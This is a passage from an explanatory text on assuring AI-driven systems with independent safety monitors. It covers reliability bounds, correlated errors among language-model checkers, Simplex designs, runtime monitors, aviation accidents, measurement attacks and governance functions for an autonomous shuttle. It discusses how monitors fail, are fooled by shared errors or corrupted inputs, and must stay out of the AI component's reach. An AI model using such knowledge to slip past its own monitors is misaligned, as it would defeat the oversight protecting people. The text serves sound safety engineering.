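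The 1 per cent is a judgement about one design, not the share of shuttles with a bad monitor. Either the design is flawless and every shuttle has full protection, or it has a flaw and every shuttle may have little more protection than the network provides. The bound of 10⁻⁵ averages over these two possibilities.

Engineers can support a small q with a precise specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures, though a single test failure would invalidate the claim. Littlewood and Rushby find values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, well-analysed channels, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities at the time.

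For systems that run continuously rather than on demand, such as a driving network, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the network's failure rate by q instead. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and q is 10⁻³, the monitor will miss a dangerous error at most once in a million hours on average.

### What the bound assumes

The bound covers only the hazards the monitor checks for. For example, a monitor that brakes for obstacles doesn't prevent the doors from opening into traffic. If the network fails dangerously on 10⁻³ of demands, and 1 in 100 of those failures is of a kind the monitor doesn't check, the unchecked failures occur on 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of demands, which doubles the total.

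The fallback must also work. If the monitor and the network use the same brakes, and the brakes fail once in 10,000 demands, the shuttle fails at least that often, however good the monitor is. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two supposedly separate safeguards. The cause can be a faulty part, such as a brake line or sensor, or a mistaken assumption that both design teams made.

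Finally, doubts about p and q must not be linked. Suppose the assessors don't know whether the company that built both parts understood the job. If it did, both parts are nearly perfect. If it didn't, p is 2 × 10⁻³ and q is 2 × 10⁻². If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻². But the shuttle's chance of failure is half of 4 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is twice the product of the averages.

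Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared causes and linked doubts by setting aside a probability C that something defeats both channels. They assume that the system then always fails, which gives the bound

C + (1 − C)·p·q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, partly because British nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a lower figure for common-cause failures. In the main example, the total becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both p and q to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Past a certain point, improving the channels therefore lowers the total by almost nothing, and the remaining effort should go into finding the causes of failure they share.

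For simple monitors with well-separated parts, Littlewood and Rushby think engineers can justify a smaller allowance. They also cite a method that works even if the doubts are linked, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95 per cent confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining doubt of up to 15 per cent is large for a safety case.

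In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the aircraft relied on whichever appeared healthier. That computer issued correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The control and the warning therefore failed from a common cause, a mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer.

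### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

The product p·q resembles a more familiar but unsound calculation, which multiplies the failure rates of two channels to get the rate at which both fail. Two channels that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands will both fail on 1 in a million only if a failure of one doesn't affect the probability that the other fails too.

In practice, some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 demand in 100 involves a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and two separate vision systems each miss one in ten such pedestrians but nobody else. Each system then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which of the dark-clothed pedestrians each system misses, both miss one in a hundred of them, which is 1 demand in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as the multiplication predicts. The general formula for two channels A and B is

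pfd of the pair = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two channels tend to fail on the same demands. Engineers rarely know it and cannot easily estimate it. The p·q bound does not need it because the bound assumes that a flawed monitor fails whenever the network does. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise uses the simple product only for cases where one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

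### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, many engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked alone from the same specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

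The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect about 126 such cases. In two of those 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

The benefit of a second program depended heavily on the pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so a monitor built from the Irvine program would have caught none of those failures. But of the 90 Virginia-Irvine pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no failures in common. A separately written second program may therefore add a lot of protection or none, and knowing each program's failure rate isn't enough to tell which.

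About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Some students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding could make the results differ. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods rather than to the specification.

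The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson do not conclude that a second version is useless. Littlewood and Rushby think people have read the result too negatively. They cite Airbus flight control systems that use differently designed software, which had apparently had no critical failures when they wrote. The experiment does show that we can't assume versions fail independently, which would have been the easiest way to quantify the benefit of a second version.

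### Shared errors between language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

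Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Buying a checker from a different vendor therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

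Later measurements support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models can also outvote a strong one.

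*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. A surprising event also makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they share no flaw.

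None of these studies measured how often a checker misses a dangerous action by an agent. The leaderboard figures show how often two models gave the same answer on questions that both got wrong. Matching wrong answers are still the worst kind for a checker that compares answers, because it treats agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

### An AI that checks another AI

A language model that checks another is a second imperfect channel. The p·q bound does not apply, because nobody can credibly claim that the checker is probably flawless. The two models also share errors, so engineers cannot find the combined failure rate by multiplying their individual rates. They should instead multiply the first model's failure rate by the share of that model's failures that the checker misses.

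Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 task in 1,000, and the checker misses 1 per cent of the mistakes in a standard test set. Multiplying these rates suggests that a harmful mistake gets through in 1 task in 100,000. But if the checker shares the misunderstandings behind many of this agent's mistakes and misses half of the mistakes, one gets through in 1 task in 2,000. The checker still halves the harm, which may well justify using it, but the first estimate would be too low by a factor of 50.

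Measuring the share of the agent's mistakes that the checker misses takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that this share is below 1 per cent, engineers need to see the checker catch about 300 real mistakes in a row. If the agent makes one mistake per 1,000 tasks, that takes about 300,000 tasks, as many as they would need to show with the same confidence that the agent and checker together fail less than once in 100,000 tasks. Engineers could plant mistakes to collect examples faster, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

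Bloomfield and Rushby want AI checkers to be both different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest these aims conflict, because more accurate models tend to share more errors. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, the graders overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company or family. A stronger checker may catch more mistakes, but its verdicts are poor evidence of how many remain.

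An AI checker is easier to justify as a middle layer between the ordinary controls and a final safety system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which a limitation system intervenes before the shutdown system is needed. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, so nobody has to prove that the limitation system fails independently of the ordinary controls. The limitation system only has to make shutdowns rarer. A second neural network on the shuttle could likewise slow the vehicle early, so that the simple emergency brake would seldom throw passengers forward.

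Engineers can also give the checker a source of information that the first model did not use. A conventional program can run an agent's code against tests, and a legal assistant's checker can look up the statute instead of relying on what a model learned in training. For legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better individual models or grounding answers in source documents, rather than taking a vote among models.

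## What if the monitor is wrong, or needs AI to see?

The p·q bound holds only for a monitor so simple that it may have no faults. A monitor that has to detect pedestrians may need a neural network, and nobody can yet claim that a neural network might be fault-free. Monitors also miss errors and raise false alarms, and automatic functions that acted on false sensor data have injured and killed people.

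### Assuredly and unassuredly guarded systems

A system that acts in the world has to predict the results of its actions. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the information it needs into a local model and a domain model. The local model represents the immediate surroundings, such as the layout of the road and the positions of vehicles and people. The domain model represents how these things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write a domain model by hand and verify it, so a monitor can check a proposed action reliably as long as the local model is correct. But in a self-driving car, the local model usually comes from a perception system that uses machine learning.

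Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if its monitor can be fully assured and uses no AI for perception or action. One example is a drone inside a geofence, where conventional navigation supplies the position and conventional guidance turns the drone back. They call a system unassuredly guarded if its monitor depends on AI. For example, a car's monitor may apply a well-verified braking formula to a list of pedestrians from a neural network, but the result can be wrong if the list is wrong.

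Some monitors use the same local model as the AI component they check, so they miss whatever it misses. Bloomfield and Rushby note this weakness in proposals such as responsibility-sensitive safety.

Engineers can give the monitor its own sensors and perception software, and the monitor can use a cruder picture of the road. The driving network has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, while the monitor can draw a generous box around anything solid. A simpler picture seems likely to be more trustworthy, but Bloomfield and Rushby say this is hard to demonstrate. The two pictures will sometimes disagree, which leads to false alarms, and both may still be wrong at the same time.

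### A detector that engineers can verify

Avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reduces collision avoidance to detecting whether obstacles exist and where they are. A vehicle that stays out of the area covered by obstacles avoids them all, so it does not need to know what they are. An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the vehicle can pass underneath.

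The crash record gives some support for concentrating on this task. Bansal and colleagues examined four fatal automated-driving crashes for which investigators had published reports. In three, the driving system had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, the Uber crash in Tempe, the changing labels caused the failure, which cannot happen with a detector that assigns no labels.

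Perception Simplex adds a conventional obstacle detector to a vehicle driven by machine learning. The detector groups the points of a laser scan by their geometry. The same team's *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) sets out which obstacles the algorithm is certain to detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. This condition leads to a safe top speed. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres on the shuttle. The detector then finds any obstacle at least 30 centimetres high by the time it is 10 metres away. With the shuttle's brakes, a stopping distance of 10 metres corresponds to about 7.8 metres per second, or 28 kilometres an hour. At its usual top speed of 36 kilometres an hour, the shuttle could hit a 30-centimetre obstacle that the network had missed.

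While the vehicle is moving, the safety software compares the obstacles the network detects with those it detects itself. If the network has missed one that the vehicle could hit, the software brakes the vehicle to a full stop. The calculation is light enough for a small on-board computer because one processor core can handle a scan of about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds.

Perception Simplex shows that engineers can assure part of a vehicle's perception without machine learning, but its guarantee assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that every obstacle is stationary or moving away. The guarantee does not yet cover people or vehicles crossing the road. This is a serious gap for the shuttle, because its main hazard is people stepping into its path.

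### Letting the monitor use machine learning

Perception Simplex also stops for obstacles beside the road, because its detector has no information about lanes. A lane detector could supply this, but these generally use machine learning, and safety engineers normally keep machine-learning outputs away from a monitor. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a monitor can use such outputs without losing its guarantee.

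The analysis represents the software as a network of functions, with an arrow from one function to another wherever a fault could pass between them. The monitor may use a machine-learning function only if no chain of arrows connects it, in either direction, to the function the monitor guards. For a monitor that guards an obstacle detector, lane detection meets this condition if neither function uses the other's output. The monitor may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as the software that prepares its images, because one fault could then cause errors in both the monitor and the detector. It also may not use functions that take the obstacle detector's output, because connecting them to the monitor would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

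Under these conditions, the vehicle still avoids the collision if the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector is correct. The other assumptions of Perception Simplex remain. If both detectors fail, neither design guarantees safety, but the newer one carries more risk. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error leads to a dangerous action directly, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also disables the monitor. The chance of a dangerous action is then

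f₁ + f₂·f₃·(1 − f₁)

compared with f₁ for Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂·(1 − f₁) with no monitor. If f₁ is 0.1 and the other two are 0.5, the results are about 33 per cent for the newer design, 10 per cent for Perception Simplex and 55 per cent with no monitor.

Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car that has lost track of its lane is already in danger, just as a car with failed brakes is. That is reasonable, but how often the two detectors fail together also matters. Both use the same sensor data, and in the test vehicle both outputs came from a single end-to-end network. Glare, for example, might mislead both at once even though neither uses the other's output.

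The researchers tested the designs in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic, and made the driving network ignore a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the network alone hit it in all ten runs. Both safety designs prevented every collision by stopping the vehicle, so it never finished the route. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no vehicle hit it. The vehicle with Perception Simplex finished only one run in ten because it kept braking for an obstacle that was not in its way. With lane information, it finished seven, but drove more slowly than the network alone. Lane information clearly made the design more useful, though ten runs of one scenario are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

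Synergistic Simplex also sends information from the monitor back to the driving software. When the monitor rejects an action, it reports which limit the action broke and requests another. It checks the new action and brakes if that one also fails, so the exchange does not weaken the guarantee. In a second simulator, a vehicle with this feature got past an obstacle in its own lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. The feature helps only when the driving software replans early enough.

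### Narrower conditions and a simpler task

Engineers can also make perception easier by limiting what the monitor must handle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss automatic emergency braking, which needs only a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how the car brakes. They consider strong assurance feasible within a very narrow operational design domain, or micro-ODD, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour.

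Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the objections to emergency braking. The brake may trigger unnecessarily, or brake hard where slowing earlier would have been enough. It may also cause a rear-end collision. It does nothing about other dangers, and one classification of crashes in the United States has 37 categories. They report that in tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against collisions from the side at intersections. Emergency braking also doesn't help when robotaxis obstruct emergency crews, which San Francisco has reported dozens of times.

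One reply is that in the last second before a collision, a vehicle can do little but brake or swerve, however the danger arose, so a few simple guards might cover most emergencies. Each guard could have its own micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking might suit city traffic, while a highway guard could use cameras with conventional software to look further ahead and reduce speed. A selector would have to recognise the current conditions and activate the right guard. It would probably need machine learning, but telling a highway from a city street is much easier than finding every pedestrian.

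A middle layer, like the limitation system in a nuclear plant, can reduce harsh stops. Suppose the driving network classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and would brake hard at the last moment. A separate AI-based safety system could move the car into another lane well before then.

Designers can also change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle on a dedicated, isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to perceive traffic. A conventional monitor could check its position and speed much as it would for a geofenced drone. A city would have to pay for the track, and the shuttle could no longer serve stops on shared streets. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the city wanted the shuttle for.

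### How well do machine-learning monitors detect errors?

Other monitors try to judge whether the AI component's answer is reliable, without building a second picture of the road. This is difficult because the correct answer is rarely available during operation. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that developers use changes in a model's inputs or predictions as a substitute for measuring its errors.

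Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this approach on a small network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped the real runway too little.

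They placed three monitors in series. An operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path for which engineers designed the system. An unfamiliar-image monitor measures properties such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images with values that were rare in training. An internal-values monitor examines numbers from the network's last layer before the output and rejects detections whose numbers fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections. The results, as percentages of all test images, were:

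| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught 48 per cent of the wrong answers, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The network was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images they accepted, compared with 20 per cent when nothing was monitored. About 38 per cent of the answers rejected by the internal-values monitor were wrong, compared with about 22 per cent for each of the others.

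These figures are somewhat unfair to the operating-conditions monitor, whose job is to reject images taken outside the conditions the system was designed for, even if the network answers correctly. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their method and used a strict test of accuracy, so more advanced monitors may do much better. Still, they conclude that such monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

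The study also shows that detecting an unfamiliar input is different from detecting a wrong answer, because a network can be right about an image unlike any in its training and wrong about one that looks ordinary. With moderate fog added, the network was wrong on 26 per cent of images. The unfamiliar-image monitor caught about three-quarters of these errors but also rejected about four-fifths of the correct answers. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the same monitor caught only about one error in six.

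When heavy noise made the network wrong on 82 per cent of images, the internal-values monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. It relies on numbers from inside the network, and the noise had corrupted those too. The unfamiliar-image monitor caught all the errors in this test, but only because it rejected every image.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for a single check can be intolerable over an hour. The shuttle's monitor makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour. If 1 check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the expected number of needless interventions is

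36,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.6 an hour

The shuttle would brake unnecessarily about 36 times in a ten-hour day. To reduce this to once a month, or once in 300 hours of operation, the monitor would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 1 check in 11 million.

Needless stops can do more harm than the monitor prevents. Suppose 1 hard stop in 10,000 injures a standing passenger and, without a monitor, the network would hit a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. Over those 10,000 hours, the monitor would prevent at most one collision and cause between three and four injuries. A collision would probably be worse than a fall, but the operator could hardly ignore the falls. False alarms also lead people to weaken safeguards, as Uber did when it programmed its one-second pause.

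The monitor could wait for two alarms in a row before it brakes. If false alarms were independent, the rate would fall to about one needless stop in 2,800 hours. The delay of a tenth of a second would add only one metre to the stopping distance at the shuttle's top speed. But false alarms are not independent, because a plastic bag in front of the shuttle or mud on the scanner is still there a tenth of a second later. This clustering means fewer separate stops than the figure of 3.6 suggests, but it also makes waiting for a second alarm much less effective.

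### When an automatic function causes the harm

Two airliner accidents show that automatic intervention can be dangerous even in conventionally engineered systems. Both involved the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Doing that because of a false reading can injure or kill people on board.

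On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pitched it nose-down. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

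One of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack units produced brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. The flight computers compared data from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those two differed greatly from the other units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every fault, but not repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had failed to reveal the flaw.

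The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path. One case in that many hours is within the rate that certification rules allow for an event of this severity. A system can therefore meet its numerical safety target and still injure 119 people on one flight. Airbus later redesigned the calculation.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta. The crash killed 189 people, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). The official investigation report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), attributes the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, an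 automatic system that pushed the nose down and that Boeing had not disclosed to pilots. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but nobody fixed them because the defect report was incomplete. AVweb's news article *Lion Air* adds that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond.

Boeing then changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never commands more than pilots can override with the control column. Each change corresponds to a design lesson that needs some care when applied to other systems.

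A safeguard needs more than one source of data and a plan for when the sources disagree. With two sensors, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. MCAS can stay off when this happens, but the shuttle's emergency brake should slow the shuttle, because one of its sensors may be right about a person in the road. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but Qantas 72 had three sensors, and the software that combined their readings was flawed. Engineers therefore need to test such software against sensors that fail repeatedly or intermittently, as well as sensors that stop working entirely.

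Engineers should also limit what the safeguard can do, so that people can survive a false activation. The safeguard must still be able to handle a real emergency. The shuttle's monitor must be able to brake fully, but it does not need to accelerate or steer. It can also brake gradually when there is room. Qantas 72 suggests that limiting how long a safeguard acts is not enough on its own.

Finally, people need a safe way to disengage the function. They have to know that the function exists, recognise when it is going wrong, and have a control that overrides it. The AI component must still be unable to bypass an external mechanism, so the override has to use a path the component cannot reach. On the shuttle, releasing the emergency brake should give control to the attendant rather than back to the network.

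The two accidents are a reason to analyse every safeguard as a possible source of hazards, including the case where it acts when nothing is wrong. They are not a good argument for moving these functions into an AI component, because a neural network that relied on the same false angle could also have lowered the nose.

### When someone corrupts the measurements

Engineers can sometimes estimate how often a sensor will fail by accident, but not how often someone will deliberately interfere with it, because an adversary does not act at a fixed rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines what this means for the Simplex architecture, whose guarantee normally assumes that the monitor knows the system's true state or has an estimate with only limited random errors. The study concerns learned software that controls mobile phone networks, where many measurements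 come from devices the operator does not control.

The main result states when a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition, the test for whether the fallback must take over. Suppose an adversary may control up to q measurement channels, and the measurements are otherwise free of noise. The monitor can then keep the system safe without interrupting it needlessly only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones still determine the part of the state that matters for safety.

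For example, suppose several sensors measure the free distance ahead of the shuttle, and one of them may be corrupt. With only two sensors, the monitor cannot determine which is right if they disagree. A third sensor solves this because the two uncorrupted sensors will agree. Removing any two of the three leaves one, which is enough to determine the distance, so the condition holds for q = 1. To tolerate two corrupt sensors, the shuttle would need five.

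The monitor does not need complete information about the system. On the shuttle, it has to determine whether there is room to stop, but not the exact position of every pedestrian. In Al-Eryani's model of a phone network, having the monitor determine only a safety-relevant quantity raised the number of corrupt channels it could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on the quantity.

If the condition does not hold, a safe situation and an unsafe one can produce identical measurements, so the monitor has the same limit as a perfect AI component with too little information. It can still protect the system by intervening whenever any state that fits the measurements is unsafe, but this causes more interruptions when the system is safe.

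If the trusted channels, those an adversary cannot influence, are enough to determine the safety-relevant state, the system remains safe even if all the others are corrupt. This exact result applies only to noise-free measurements. In the one model network studied, three trusted counters raised the tolerable number of corrupt channels from two to six. For the shuttle, the result supports connecting a radar and wheel-speed sensors directly to the emergency brake, so that the brake does not depend on data that other vehicles send by radio.

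## When is a separate governance function needed?

A monitor with perfect measurements can still fail if its formula relies on an assumption that is no longer true. The shuttle's emergency brake calculates stopping distance from a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which was measured on a dry road. The shuttle slows down less quickly on ice, so it can hit an obstacle even if its sensors are accurate and its software has no faults.

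Some researchers therefore propose a second safety function, a governance function, above the monitor. The monitor checks whether a particular action is safe now, while the governance function sets what the system may do at all under present conditions. It outputs an authority level, the set of actions, speeds, tools or targets that it currently permits. In poor conditions, the shuttle's authority level might cap its speed, close part of the loop or keep it in the depot.

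### The shuttle on ice

On a dry road, the shuttle needs 15.5 metres to stop from its top speed of 10 metres per second. Suppose ice reduces its deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance becomes

10 × 0.3 + 10²/(2 × 1.5) ≈ 36.3 metres

A monitor that still assumes 4 metres per second squared triggers the brakes when only 15.5 metres remain. The shuttle covers 3 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 12.5 metres for braking. It reaches the obstacle at

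√(10² − 2 × 1.5 × 12.5) ≈ 7.9 metres per second

or about 28 kilometres an hour. The monitor was correct relative to its assumption about the brakes, and the weather had made that assumption false.

Fog makes things worse. If the shuttle's sensors can see only 25 metres, a brake that waits for an obstacle to appear is too late even with the right figure for ice, and the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 5.8 metres per second. It has to slow down before there is anything to detect. The highest speed from which it can stop within 25 metres is the solution of

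0.3v + v²/3 = 25

which is about 8.2 metres per second, or 30 kilometres an hour.

The governance function has to give the monitor the new braking figure as well as limit the network's speed. With the speed capped at 8.2 metres per second, a monitor still using the dry-road figure would not trigger braking until 10.9 metres remained, and the shuttle would hit the obstacle at about 6.5 metres per second.

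The monitor can't easily find this figure itself, because the shuttle's wheels give little indication at a steady speed of how much grip they would have in an emergency stop. Better clues come from a road thermometer, the city's gritting schedule, a brake test at the depot, or a report from another shuttle that has just skidded. These clues change over minutes or hours, whereas the monitor works in tenths of a second.

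### The parts of a governance function

A governance function can be written as

next level = G(e, h, current level)

Here e is the state of the environment and h is the health of the system. For the shuttle, G could be a short table:

| Conditions | Speed limit (m/s) | Braking figure for the monitor (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed dry road, visibility at least 25 m | 10 | 4 |
| Wet, icy or unknown road, visibility at least 25 m | 8.2 | 1.5 |
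| Any road, visibility 10 to 25 m | 5 | 1.5 |
| Visibility below 10 m, or a fault in a safety sensor | Go slowly to the next safe stopping place and wait | 1.5 |

The limits account only for stationary obstacles, so a real table would need lower speeds where people or vehicles may be moving towards the shuttle.

The system's health matters because a fault can remove some abilities and leave others intact. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, rate a vehicle's remaining capability after a fault by the weakest layer the task requires. If the brakes keep 90 per cent of their performance and the sensors keep 50 per cent, they rate the vehicle at 50 per cent. They also check each direction separately, since a vehicle may have good sensor coverage overall but none on one side. A shuttle that has lost its left-hand radar might still be fit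 for a route with only right turns.

The function must also account for how reliable its information is. Suppose the weather service gives a 10 per cent chance of ice. The road is most likely dry, but if the city tolerates only one failure in 100,000 demands, a 10 per cent chance that the monitor's formula is wrong is too high to ignore. The function should set the level for the worst condition it cannot rule out with the required confidence. It should also give less weight to older information, since the road may have changed since a temperature reading taken two hours ago.

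Changes between levels need separate rules. If fog closes in while the shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second, it takes about five seconds to slow gently to 5, during which it exceeds the new level's speed limit. The function should therefore respond to falling visibility before it reaches the limit. To avoid rapid switching when visibility hovers around 25 metres, the function could lower the level at 25 metres but raise it only after visibility has stayed above 30 metres for ten minutes. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and it serves the same purpose as the latch on a fallback controller.

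When information is missing, the usual default is the lowest level that could apply. This works for one shuttle that can pull into a bus stop, but it can be dangerous when a large fleet loses a shared data feed, because all the vehicles may stop at once.

Someone must also be able to restore authority. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a pipeline for AI agents in which each stage can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it, so that an attacker cannot talk the system into looser limits. The paper leaves measuring the pipeline's performance to later work. A shuttle operator who applied the rule strictly would need a person to approve every return to full speed after a patch of fog. A reasonable compromise is to restore authority automatically for conditions that sensors measure well, and to require a technician to restore it after a sensor fault.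 The driving network should not influence the decision in either case.

### Existing forms

The most familiar form is monitoring the operational design domain (ODD). Under the standard ISO 34503, a vehicle that reaches the border of its ODD must either hand over to a user who is ready to drive or begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The manoeuvre aims to bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, which the standard vocabulary for automated driving defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

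But stopping isn't always safe. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this strategy unsafe under their assumptions.

Brettin and colleagues also describe a gap in the common practice of having a remote operator guide a driverless car through places outside its ODD, such as a construction site. If the connection fails partway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the driving system is already outside the conditions in which it can stop the car safely. They therefore want to limit the ODD to places where a dedicated system on the vehicle can complete a suitable minimal-risk manoeuvre without help. The shuttle, for example, would enter a stretch of road only if it could still reach a safe stopping place after a fault. They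 demonstrate the idea on a single use case.

A vehicle can also have levels between full operation and stopping. Ferreira and Fallahi distinguish three policies after a fault: continue normally, drive with reduced ability, or perform only the minimal-risk manoeuvre. The choice affects the hardware, because a vehicle that must keep driving needs more working sensors than one that only has to pull over. Their results come from an invented vehicle with made-up parameters. Oktenli proposes four authority levels for a drone, based on the system's confidence in its sensors. In 250 simulated runs in a web browser, the drone changed level in about 150 milliseconds of simulated time, but this has not been confirmed on an aircraft.

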